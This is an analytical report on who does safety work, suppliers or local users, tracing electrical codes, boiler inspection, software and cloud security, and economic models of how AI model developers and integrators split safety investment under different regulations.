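AI that looks for security flaws in software gives a clearer example of a queue. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) covered security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, or about 22 waiting for each one fixed. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to understand each report, decide whether it matters, and make sure a repair doesn't break something else. AI can help write the repair, but it can't publish it in someone else's project without permission.

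The list may exaggerate the problem, since some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed some flaws that were not yet marked as fixed. Companies that control their own software can also move faster. Microsoft, which has paid engineers and authority over its own code, fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. But its customers are not protected until they install the updates.

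### What can AI supply, and what needs consent?

AI can supply some complements almost entirely. It can write code that connects two systems, clean inconsistent records and document how a process works. For an insurer whose old computer applies twenty years of policy rules, this could remove much of what made co-invention so expensive in the 1990s. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. This is a large concession from someone who expects slow diffusion, because much technical integration work fits that description. People still have to choose the specification. An AI can find a rule that refuses claims for flooded basements, but the insurer's managers have to decide whether to keep it.

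AI can make testing and training cheaper, but people still have to do part of both. It can generate thousands of test claims in minutes, but somebody has to know the right answers to the difficult ones. It can tutor each employee, but the employee still needs time to practise. Some tests also depend on events in the outside world. Researchers in the Swedish breast-screening trial had to wait two years to find out which cancers radiologists had missed, and a more intelligent AI would not have made those cancers appear sooner.

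Permits, liability and authority depend on decisions by other people or organisations. AI can draft a permit application, gather the evidence and answer questions about it, but a regulator must grant the permit. A court or a contract determines who pays for a mistake. Within a firm, someone with the authority must allow the AI to approve payments or refuse claims.

These differences matter more as the technical work gets quicker. Suppose integrating a claims model takes 100 days: 40 for code, data and documents, 30 for testing and training, and 30 for approvals. If AI does the code, data and document work ten times faster and halves the time for testing and training, the project takes 49 days. Approvals then account for 61 per cent of the time, up from 30, and the project cannot take less than 30 days unless they get faster too.

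Consent can be quick. A manager can give an agent access to a shared folder in a minute, and may be more willing to after seeing it work well for a month. Better AI can therefore speed up consent, especially when competitors are already using it. It takes longer to change a national rule that two radiologists must read every scan, because the people who want the change can't make it on their own.

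More capable AI can also make consent harder to get. In September, as OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). If governments respond to more powerful models with stricter rules, firms might find it harder to get each new model approved, even if it is easier to connect.

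### What each side expects by the end of 2028

Aschenbrenner made the boldest forecast, that AI might be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI aimed for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, and Narayanan thinks that the slowest stage, in which organisations adapt, has barely started. Amodei's view implies that start-ups and software will change very rapidly, with large and regulated organisations some way behind.

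Patel's forecast for these two years is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than his language suggests. He expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. He disagrees with them mainly about what will happen once AI can learn on the job. Patel would expect firms to adopt it faster than they hire people, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect testing, law and reorganisation to keep adoption slow. Sarma and colleagues warn that this disagreement may be hard to settle before such systems exist.

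Some differences should still be visible by the end of 2028. The table lists results that would fit each position, though neither side has committed to these measures.

| Measure | If AI increasingly integrates itself | If diffusion stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Days needed to deploy similar systems | Fall sharply with each new model, even at customers with old systems | Fall for technical work, but much less for testing and approval |
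| Firms that gain most | Firms with the best models, whether or not they redesigned their work | Firms that reorganised |
| Software releases | Start to grow nearly as fast as the amount of code | Continue to grow much more slowly than code |
| Security flaws | Maintainers fix them about as fast as AI finds them | The backlog keeps growing |
| Serious decisions, such as refusing a large claim | AI makes many of them alone | People still approve most of them |

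The number of days will be useful only if suppliers record working time and waiting time separately. If a better model cuts a project from 70 working days to 10 but a committee still takes three months to approve it, each side will have been right about part of the process.

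## Who made electricity and computing safe?

Approval often takes a long time because somebody has to check that a new system is safe in a particular place. American cities faced this problem with electricity in the 1880s. Suppliers could do some of the safety work once for all their customers, but the rest had to be done in each building. Fire insurers paid for fire damage, so they did much to settle how this work was divided.

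### From threats to a shared code

On 19 October 1881, New York's board of fire underwriters, an association of insurers, resolved to give owners of buildings with bare electric wires or open arc lamps ten days to make them safe. If the owners refused, the board would advise its members to cancel the owners' insurance. *Electrical Fire Hazards* (Day, 1918), a course of lectures by an insurance inspector, quotes this resolution and the rules that followed in January 1882. The rules were short and vague. For example, wires had to be "thoroughly and doubly coated with some approved material".

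The Edison Electric Light Co. complained in a bulletin that month that fires from competing arc lights had prejudiced insurers against it too. A careful supplier could therefore lose business because of a careless one's accidents, so it had a reason to support common rules.

By the mid-1890s there were too many sets of electrical rules. In March 1896, delegates from electrical, insurance, engineering and architects' associations met in New York for the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules and compared five American and British sets. For one thickness of wire, some American insurers allowed a current of 175 amperes and others 218. The president of the generating companies' association complained that its members often had to throw out stock because it no longer met the rules. A conference committee recommended that equipment manufacturers attend future meetings but have no vote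 on the rules. The manufacturers knew their products best, but they could also gain from rules that favoured those products.

The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897 set central requirements for things that were the same in any building. Rubber-covered wire had to keep its insulation after two weeks under water, and most switches had to work at 50 per cent above their rated current. The Code left many other decisions to the local "Inspection Department having jurisdiction", such as whether a transformer could stand inside a building and whether a motor needed a protective case. A motor in a clean office needs less protection than one surrounded by flour dust, and a committee in New York could not know where each motor would be installed.

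### What each group could see and control

| Who | What they could see | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| Generating company | Its own station and lines, and each customer's demand | Whether to connect a building |
| Wiring contractor | The wires before plaster covered them | Workmanship and choice of fittings |
| Appliance maker | Its own designs and factory | How safe each product was when it left the factory |
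| Fire insurer | Fires in many buildings | Premiums and cover |
| Underwriters Laboratories | How competing products failed in tests | Which products carried its label |
| Local inspector | The installation in its surroundings | Approval, where a city or insurer required it |
| Owner or tenant | Daily use and later changes | Which lamps, appliances and fuses to use |

Generating companies could enforce safety most simply, by refusing to supply current. But they did not necessarily know how a customer's building was wired, so they relied on other people's inspections, which could cause trouble when inspectors disagreed. In 1908 the New York Edison Company cut off current to an electrical contractor, Paul Tismer, who refused to pay $2.50 for a certificate from the fire underwriters. According to Scott, a judge who heard the case at an earlier stage, an underwriters' inspector had reported that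 the wiring was unsafe, although the city had approved it.

In *Tismer v. New York Edison Co* (1920), the New York Court of Appeals accepted that a supplier could insist on safe wiring and make reasonable rules to check it. But the company's contract had asked for the approval of "the constituted authorities", and the underwriters were only a private association, so the company had to pay three years of penalties at five dollars a day.

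Insurers had a financial reason to inspect the mills they covered, because an inspection mainly benefited the company that insured the mill. Research on products benefited many insurers at once, so each had less reason to pay for it alone. Suppose testing a new switch costs $1,000 and would prevent $5,000 of fire damage, spread evenly among 50 insurers. Each would save only $100, so none would pay for the test alone. If they split the cost, each would pay $20 to save $100.

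Insurers shared the cost of testing. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, insurers considered refusing to cover the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago because of its miles of untested wiring. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect it. Merrill then founded a testing bureau with backing from insurers and some equipment makers, and issued its first official report in March 1894. The report covered asbestos paper sold as fireproof insulation, which was fireproof but not an electrical insulator.

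The bureau became Underwriters Laboratories, which began putting labels on approved products in 1906. Manufacturers paid for each test whether or not the product passed, and about half did. This reduced the tester's temptation to sell approval, although a laboratory that depends on manufacturers' fees may still want to please them.

Testing a sample in a laboratory could not show whether the next ten thousand copies would be as good, as Merrill pointed out in a 1914 speech reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012). By then 60 per cent of the organisation's work was done outside its laboratories. Its inspectors visited about 1,000 factories to check goods against the approved samples, and for some industries they also collected products after months or years of use and tested them again. Central testing therefore required a great deal of local work at factories and in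 customers' buildings.

Central testing could also spread a mistake. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its early work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. It had tested how the material withstood fire but not whether the fibres harmed people's lungs.

### Why inspection stayed local

Enforcement varied from city to city. At the 1896 conference, a delegate from Pittsburgh said that insurers could enforce the rules themselves in some places, while other places needed city laws. Massachusetts already required each city to appoint an inspector of wires. William Brophy, who had experience with inspection in Boston, found that established firms usually cooperated. He had more trouble with unqualified people who did cheap work and hid it from the inspectors.

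Some faults could be found only by inspecting the building. Day describes a basement kitchen where somebody put up a metal ceiling over the existing wires without telling the inspectors. Damp broke down the insulation, and current reached the metal and started a fire. The wire's manufacturer and the power company could hardly have known about the ceiling.

In another building, the original wiring was good, but someone replaced 16-candlepower lamps with 150-candlepower ones, and the circuits then carried far too much current. Fuses should have melted and cut it off, but someone had fitted 30-ampere fuses where the rules allowed 10 and had bridged the main fuse block with strips of lead. The fire did $8,000 of damage. An inspector would have been right to approve the building when it was new. Day had also found ten-cent coins in place of fuses. Circuit breakers, which people can reset without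 replacing anything, later removed much of the temptation to use coins.

Cases like these show how fires started, but they don't measure how many fires the Code prevented. A fall in electrical fires per building could also have come from better materials or more experienced electricians. The total number of electrical fires could rise even as wiring became safer, because far more buildings had electricity and people used it for more things. Electric light also replaced gas and oil lamps, which also caused fires.

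The division of work has nevertheless lasted. IEEE's *National electric code* describes how American states and cities adopt the Code, sometimes with amendments, and enforce it through local permits and inspections. Inspectors also use lists of products that Underwriters Laboratories and similar organisations have tested. The utility Mississippi Power does not inspect its customers' wiring, but where the law requires an inspection, it waits for an authorised inspector's approval before connecting them.

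### Steam boilers: inspection came first

Boilers had similar problems earlier. Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* reports almost one explosion every four days in the United States during the 1850s. In 1865 the explosion of the river steamer *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people. The next year, businessmen and engineers founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which now belongs to Munich Re. The company inspected the boilers it insured, and it had to pay if its inspectors missed something.

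In 1869 Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* published a report from a company with 2,500 boilers under its care. One was slightly damaged during the month. An inspector examined it at once, and the insurer paid for the repair. Owners who paid for inspections were probably more careful than others to begin with, so the inspections may not fully explain this good record.

Inspectors who see thousands of boilers can learn which designs fail, and Hartford eventually turned these lessons into general standards. A timeline from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors dates these standards to 1888 and their adoption by the boiler makers' association to 1889. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes the engineering code that the society first produced in 1914. Some manufacturers opposed the code's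 pressure limits, and some railway managers wanted different inspection rules.

Boiler explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, but the boiler code was not the only reason. Makers had also replaced wrought iron with steel and improved their designs, and many factories had switched from steam engines to electric motors.

### Computing: safer defaults

Software companies also took over protection that users once had to arrange themselves. In August 2003 the Blaster worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many people had not installed it. A year later, Microsoft released an update that turned on Windows' firewall by default, so it blocked unrequested connections even for people who did not know it existed.

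Browser makers did something similar for websites. Google's Chrome, launched in 2008, ran web pages in a "sandbox", a restricted part of the computer's software. An attacker who took control of a page would still have to break out of the sandbox to reach the user's files. Chrome also updated itself, so Google could fix most users' browsers within days or weeks.

Programming languages can prevent some mistakes before anyone runs the program. In older languages such as C, a small error can let an attacker write into parts of the computer's memory that should be out of reach. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70 per cent of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. According to Google, memory errors fell from 76 per cent of the security flaws in its Android phone software in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024,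 as its programmers wrote more new code in safer languages. Other defences improved over the same years, so the change of language may not explain the whole fall.

But neither a browser nor a programming language can determine who should be allowed to read a file. A shop owner wants everyone to see the price list and almost nobody to see customers' addresses, so a setting that lets anyone read a file is right for the first and a serious breach for the second.

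### Who is responsible in the cloud?

Cloud companies, which rent out computers and software over the internet, divide security work with their customers under a "shared responsibility" model. Amazon Web Services handles what it calls security "of" the cloud, which means protecting the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers' systems separate. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which includes deciding who may use its accounts and data. The division depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual computer has to keep its operating system up to date, while one who rents a finished email service leaves that to the provider but still has to manage passwords and accounts.

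The research firm Gartner forecast that customers would be at fault in 99 per cent of cloud security failures up to 2025. This figure is often repeated, but Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons* report gives better evidence because it is based on actual incidents. In the first half of 2025, attackers got in through weak or missing passwords and other credentials in nearly half of the incidents studied, and through faulty settings in just under 30 per cent. Both are mostly the customer's responsibility. However, Google classified the incidents itself and, because it sells cloud services, had an interest in finding customers responsible. IBM's 2023 study of data breaches, both in and outside the cloud, found that about 11 per cent began with faulty cloud settings.

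Counting incidents also understates the importance of providers' faults, because one fault can affect many customers. In 2023 hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations. Better customer passwords would not have stopped the attack, and an American government review board concluded that Microsoft should have prevented it.

A provider can sometimes make a customer's mistake less harmful. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One, which had misconfigured a firewall on Amazon's cloud. Amazon said its own systems had worked as designed. Some American senators argued that Amazon should have protected customers against this well-known kind of attack, and later that year the company introduced an extra defence against it. Since 2023, Amazon has also blocked public access to new file stores unless the customer chooses to allow it,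 which makes customers less likely to publish private data by accident.

### When central safety work was enough

Centralized safety work was most useful against hazards common to all uses. An overloaded wire gets hot whether it is in a bakery or a bank, and a memory error can let in an attacker whatever the program is for. One laboratory or software company can study such a hazard once and share what it learns with everyone.

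But the same hazard can need different fixes in different places. Every circuit needs protection from too much current, but the right fuse depends on the wire. A browser's sandbox, however, can protect people on almost any website without their help. Suppliers could do most of the safety work when one fix suited nearly everywhere and the few customers who needed something different could change it.

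Safety work still had to be done locally when it depended on facts available only at the site, such as what touched a wire behind a ceiling or who should see a file. Central organisations could help by setting limits, training inspectors and choosing defaults that reduced the damage from mistakes. They also learned from local failures, as boiler insurers did, so they could take on more of the work over time.

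The developer of a general AI model can train it to refuse some uses. A power company could cut off a whole building, but it could not supply current that would run a safe lamp and not a dangerous one.

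## Do market incentives place safety work with model developers or integrators?

A model developer may be able to make its AI safer for every customer at once and still decide the work is not worth the cost. The decision depends on how much more customers will pay for safer AI, and on what they will do if the developer leaves the work to them. Two recent economic models of this choice build on older ideas about who should prevent accidents and what happens when several parties share the job.

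### Who can prevent harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In *The Costs of the Costs of Accidents*, Coleman credits him with the framework and language lawyers now use to debate accidents. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that the aim is to minimise the combined cost of injuries, precautions, spreading losses and running the legal system, which means accepting some accidents because preventing them would cost more.

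Suppose an AI model sometimes misreads figures in scanned tables, and these errors would cost each of 20 insurers $50,000. The developer could fix the fault for $300,000, or each insurer could add its own check for $20,000. Twenty checks would cost $400,000, so it would be cheaper for the developer to fix the fault. If only ten insurers used the model, their checks would cost $200,000 and would be the cheaper option.

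Real cases are often harder to decide. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research organisation LawAI, gives the example of a person who relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company that built the product could have added a warning, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which precaution would have been cheapest.

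The answer is clearer when preventing harm requires knowledge that only one party has. *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, a 2024 opinion article in The Regulatory Review, argues that a stockbroker using a general AI model is much better placed than the developer to avoid breaking securities rules. The rough guide in *Mapping AI Policy* is that developers are often better placed to deal with harms common to all uses, and integrators and deployers with harms that depend on the circumstances. This matches the history of electricity and computing.

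Reducing a harm often requires several parties to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of its cost is likely to do too little. Looking only for the one party that can prevent the harm most cheaply can therefore leave useful work undone.

### When safety depends on several parties

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian distinguishes three ways people's efforts can combine, using city walls as an example. If a single wall's strength depends on the combined work of all its builders, the city's safety depends on total effort. If attackers can climb over the wall's lowest point, safety depends on the weakest effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best effort.

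In an insurer's claims system, the safety efforts of the model developer and the insurer can combine in three ways. The developer's training and the insurer's own examples both reduce the number of misread figures, so these efforts add up. If both companies screen incoming letters for fraud, the better screen may catch nearly everything the other would. But if medical records can leak from the developer's computers or through the insurer's access settings, strong protection in one place does not make up for weak protection in the other.

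Varian finds that when safety depends on total or best effort and everyone acts in their own interest, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others rely on it. That party does too little because it ignores the benefit to the others, and another party might have been able to do the work at lower cost. When safety depends on the weakest effort, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, since nobody benefits from being more careful than the least careful party.

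Adding parties with different costs makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort, because one of the newcomers may be unusually good at the work, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest effort, because one may be unusually bad at it. Calabresi's principle also works better in total-effort systems. If the party that can prevent losses most cheaply can do the whole job, making it pay for everyone's losses gives it the right incentive. Varian finds that if every party has to do its share, the law needs to set a standard of care for each.

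The order in which they act also matters, and developers of general models normally act first. Suppose a developer would do 10 units of safety work if the integrator did none, and the integrator would do 9 if the developer did none. If the developer acts first, it can do nothing and leave the integrator to do 9. The product is slightly less safe, but the developer avoids the whole cost of doing safety work itself.

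### How the market might divide the work

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one developer that supplies several competing integrators, such as travel agencies that each put a chatbot on their website. The chatbot reduces their costs, but it may give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which can damage an agency's reputation or lead to a fine.

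The developer first decides how much safety work to do. Each integrator then bargains with the developer over the fee for using its AI. Next, the integrators choose how much safety work to add, and finally how much to sell. Only the integrators pay for accidents, so the developer's only reason to prevent them is that integrators will pay more for safer AI.

If the developer does n units of safety work and an integrator does k, the integrator's product has

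effective safety = k + n^ρ.

A unit of work could be one example collected for safety training. The integrator's examples count in full because they come from its own use of the AI. The developer's examples are more general and count for less. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures transferability, which is how much of the developer's protection carries over to a particular use. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units of the developer's work add only 10 to effective safety, but they do so for every integrator at once. Tsoy gives the developer's AI a starting value of n = 1 for the safety it has before any extra work.

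Each integrator has a level of effective safety, k_m, beyond which more work of its own would cost more than it saved. It adds whatever is missing:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

If k_m is 10 and the developer contributes 4, the integrator adds 6. If the developer contributes 12, the integrator adds nothing.

For example, suppose ρ is 0.5 and k_m is 10. Each unit of work costs either side 1, integrators pay a flat subscription, and equal bargaining power gives the developer half of what each integrator gains from using its AI. The developer's contribution, n^ρ, is then a quarter of the number of integrators, up to 10.

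| Number of integrators | Developer's contribution to each product | Work added by each integrator | Effective safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 (the starting value) | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With 20 integrators, raising the developer's contribution from 4 to 5 takes 9 more units of work (25 instead of 16). Each integrator can then do one unit less, which saves 20 units in total. The developer receives half of that saving, 10 units, through higher fees, so the step is worthwhile. Going from 5 to 6 would take 11 more units and bring in the same 10, so the developer stops at 5. With four integrators, the developer would gain only 2 units from each step, and it would not go past 1 because the step from 1 to 2 takes 3.

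Once there are more than 40 integrators, they have already cut their safety work to zero. The developer's contribution keeps rising slowly because it can still charge more for preventing further accidents. If accident losses halve whenever effective safety doubles, the developer's contribution would reach about 12.6 with 80 integrators.

Keeping k_m at 10 simplifies the calculation. In Tsoy's full model, k_m falls as more integrators compete, because each earns less and has less reason to invest. Adding integrators can therefore make products less safe at first, but it makes them safer once the developer is doing all the safety work.

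Transferability has a large effect on who does the work. The next table keeps 20 integrators and changes only ρ.

| Transferability, ρ | Cost to the developer of supplying all 10 | What the developer chooses to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,153 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 26 | At least 10 |

If the integrators did all the safety work themselves, they would spend 9 each, or 180 in total. Central safety work costs far less than that when transferability (ρ) is 0.7, but it is a very poor way to supply full protection when ρ is 0.3. A fairly small error in estimating transferability could therefore reverse the answer about who should do most of the work.

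The way a developer charges also affects how much it contributes. A fee for every use raises the integrator's cost per sale, so the integrator loses sales to its rivals. Each dollar the developer collects therefore reduces the integrator's profit by more than a dollar, which makes the integrator less willing to pay. If integrators' products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), charging by use would reduce the developer's contribution from 5 to 3.9.

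Tsoy also finds that competition among several developers lowers fees without changing the amount of safety work. This holds only if integrators find it difficult to switch developers. Otherwise, developers would cut their prices until none could recover the cost of its safety work.

### Why the developer may do too little

In the example with 20 integrators, the developer spends 24 and the integrators spend 100 in total. If the developer supplied all 10, it would spend 99 and the integrators would spend nothing. The products would be just as safe, and the industry would save 25.

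The developer does not do this because it would spend another 75 and get back only 50 in higher fees. The integrators would gain the other 50, so they could cover the developer's shortfall of 25 and still be better off. But each would prefer the others to pay. They also negotiate their fees after the developer has done the work, when it can no longer threaten to do less. Fire insurers faced a similar problem over testing electrical equipment and solved it by paying for a laboratory together.

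When integrators make up for a developer's low contribution to safety work, the low contribution wastes money but does not make products less safe. It can make them less safe once integrators have stopped doing safety work altogether, because the developer still collects only part of the benefit of preventing another accident and nobody else is adding to its work.

Integrators, by contrast, generally do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can gain sales, partly at its rivals' expense, so it has more reason to invest than the industry as a whole does. This doesn't show that integrators do more safety work than is best for the public, since industry profit leaves out harm to anyone else.

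### How a weak rule could reduce safety

A government might respond by requiring integrators to make their products reasonably safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a rule could make a product less safe than it would be with no rule.

In the simplest version of their model, a developer raises an AI product's safety to some level, d, and a single integrator can then raise it further, to s. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each pays for its own work, and doubling the work makes it four times as expensive. With all the cost and revenue parameters set to 1 and an equal split of revenue, their profits are

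developer's profit = s/2 − d²

integrator's profit = s/2 − (s − d)².

Each additional unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, of which each company gets half. Each company therefore does 0.25 units of work, because doing more would add more to its costs than to its share of the revenue. Safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the integrator's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer now knows that the integrator must reach 0.49 whatever it receives, and that the integrator can do all the safety work itself and still make a tiny profit. The developer therefore does none. Its revenue falls slightly, but it saves the whole cost of its own work, so its profit rises to 0.245 while the product's safety falls to 0.49.

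| Rule | Developer's work | Integrator's work | Safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Integrator must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Integrator must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and integrator 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A fall of 0.01 is small, but with these figures any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 would reduce safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would reduce it by nearly a quarter. If the minimum were below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so it would carry on as before.

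In the table, the companies split revenue equally. If they instead renegotiate the split to maximise their joint profit under the 0.49 rule, the developer gets about 88 per cent of the revenue and does half the work, but safety still falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the integrator alone will reduce safety. The range of such rules is narrower when the integrator gets more of the revenue.

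A strict rule on the integrator alone does make the product safer, as the third row shows. But the developer then does only enough work to keep the integrator in business, and takes all the profit. When the regulator sets a minimum for both companies, safety doubles from its original level and both earn more than they did without rules.

The companies could not easily get this result by each promising to do 0.5. Once the developer had done its part, the integrator could do 0.25 instead of 0.5 and earn 0.3125 rather than 0.25. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never agreed. Rules for both companies solve this problem by making the promises enforceable. A contract could do the same if each company could check the other's work.

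Laufer gives a simpler comparison in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If restaurants must inspect every ingredient and their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers may become less careful. He stresses that the model describes one way companies might respond and does not measure the effect of any existing law.

### Why the models disagree about weak rules

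In Tsoy's model with 20 integrators, each product already has an effective safety of 10, so a weak rule requiring 9 from integrators changes nothing. Tsoy suggests that Laufer and colleagues get different results because they use a simpler cost model and leave out competition between integrators and some of the bargaining.

Integrators respond differently to the developer in the two models, which explains much of the difference in results. Tsoy's integrators want a particular level of safety, so if the developer contributes one unit less, they add one unit more, even without a rule. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, the unregulated integrator adds 0.25 however much the developer contributes. Any cut by the developer therefore makes the finished product less safe and reduces the developer's revenue, which discourages it from cutting. A rule that forces the integrator to make up the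 difference removes most of that discouragement.

These responses follow from assumptions about costs. In Tsoy's model, each unit of an integrator's work costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so the integrator stops when total safety work reaches a fixed level. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, each unit of safety is worth the same but each additional unit of the integrator's work costs more, so it stops after a fixed amount of its own work.

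Real integrators are probably between the two. An insurer that notices more errors after an update to its AI model may well add checks. But Laufer points out that downstream companies cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from a general model. An insurer cannot make up for a cut in safety work that it does not know about, so the integrators least able to test a model are the least likely to behave as Tsoy assumes.

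Researchers could learn which model is closer to reality by watching what integrators do when a developer releases a less safe version. If integrators add enough protection to restore the old level of safety, weak rules on them are probably harmless. If they change nothing, such rules are riskier.

### When other people bear the harm

In both models, companies do safety work because accidents cost them money or because customers pay for safer products. A travel agency, for example, may lose a customer when its chatbot gives bad advice. But an accident can also hurt people who have no dealings with the developer or the integrator, such as a pedestrian hit by a badly controlled vehicle.

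Tsoy's example can include this harm. Suppose each integrator's accident losses are 100 divided by its product's effective safety, which gives the earlier k_m of 10, and every accident also costs outsiders three times as much as it costs the integrator. The calculation below leaves out sales that only shift between integrators and assumes that AI remains profitable enough for everyone to keep using it.

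| Rule, with 20 integrators | Developer's contribution | Work by each integrator | Effective safety | Total spent on safety | Accident losses, including outsiders' | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 124 | 800 | 924 |
| Developer must contribute 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 99 | 800 | 899 |
| Each product must reach 20 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 324 | 400 | 724 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 20 | 299 | 400 | 699 |

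Without any rule, the companies do the same amount of safety work as before, because harm to outsiders costs them nothing, even though the best result now requires both sides to do twice as much. Requiring more of the developer alone saves a little money but prevents no accidents, because the integrators cut their safety work by the same amount. Most of the improvement comes from a demanding requirement for the finished product, and adding a requirement for the developer makes that level of safety cheaper to reach.

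But Tsoy points out that safer AI is also cheaper to use, so companies may use more of it. If many accidents would still happen regardless of how much safety work companies did, the extra use could cause more harm than the safety work prevents. The best amount of safety work could then be lower than it would be if harm to outsiders were ignored.

In Tsoy's main model, the developer has no liability. In an extension that makes it liable, the amount of safety work does not change if the regulator moves some of the existing liability from integrators to the developer. The developer charges higher fees to cover its new risk. But making companies pay for harm that neither side paid for before increases safety work if that work can prevent most of the harm. Otherwise, the extra liability may reduce profits so much that companies invest less.

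The first part of this result holds only if the two sides negotiate both the fee and the integrator's safety work. If the developer can't check what the integrator does, or the integrator can't pay for the harm it causes, it matters which of them is liable. How the law divides these duties is a separate question.

### Disasters, enforcement and different kinds of safety

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that become predictably less common as developers and integrators collect more training data. A rare disaster may come without warning, and the companies responsible may be unable to pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is about $10 million. Even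 if it were liable for all the harm, the company would have far too little financial reason to prevent the disaster.

Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the event is inadequate for the risks of the most advanced AI, and in some respects perverse. Society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing them.

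Deliberate misuse can also make safety depend on the weakest effort. Somebody who wants help with a weapon can try many products built on the same model and use the one with the least protection. Careful work by the other integrators then makes little difference. The developer's protections matter more in this case because they apply to every product, unless an integrator can remove them.

Both models also assume that companies obey safety rules. Under the 0.49 rule, a developer that expects full compliance does nothing. If the integrator then ignores the rule and does only the 0.25 it would have chosen freely, safety falls to 0.25, half the level without regulation. If the regulator instead sets minimums of 0.5 and 1 and the integrator again does only 0.25, safety is 0.75. A minimum for the developer therefore gives some protection if enforcement against integrators fails.

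Such failures are likely because there are far more integrators than developers. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that a concentrated industry is easier to monitor, and that the certainty of being caught deters companies much more than the size of the penalty. A regulator could inspect a few large developers closely, but could probably check only a sample of the thousands of integrators.

Finally, both models treat safety as a single quantity. Tsoy shows that the results still hold for several kinds of accident if companies can work on each separately and the losses add up. Each kind then has its own transferability. In the example with 20 integrators, the developer might supply all the protection against abusive language if ρ were 0.7 for that problem, but very little of the protection against paying the wrong person if ρ were 0.3. These values are only illustrative, and researchers would have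 to measure how well real safety training transfers.

Kinds of safety can also conflict with each other or with usefulness. A developer that trains its AI to be very cautious about medical questions may protect people who ask for advice, but leave an insurer with a claims system that refuses to interpret hospital bills. The insurer might then pay to weaken the developer's protection. In both models, an integrator can only keep or increase the safety it receives, so neither covers this case.

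## Where is AI safety work done in practice?

Public documents contain much more information about safety work at model developers than at integrators. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with limited human involvement. It has entries for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, including test results, outside testing and built-in protections. The index found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries as of the end of 2025.

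| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 44% |
| Web-browsing agents | 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 66% |

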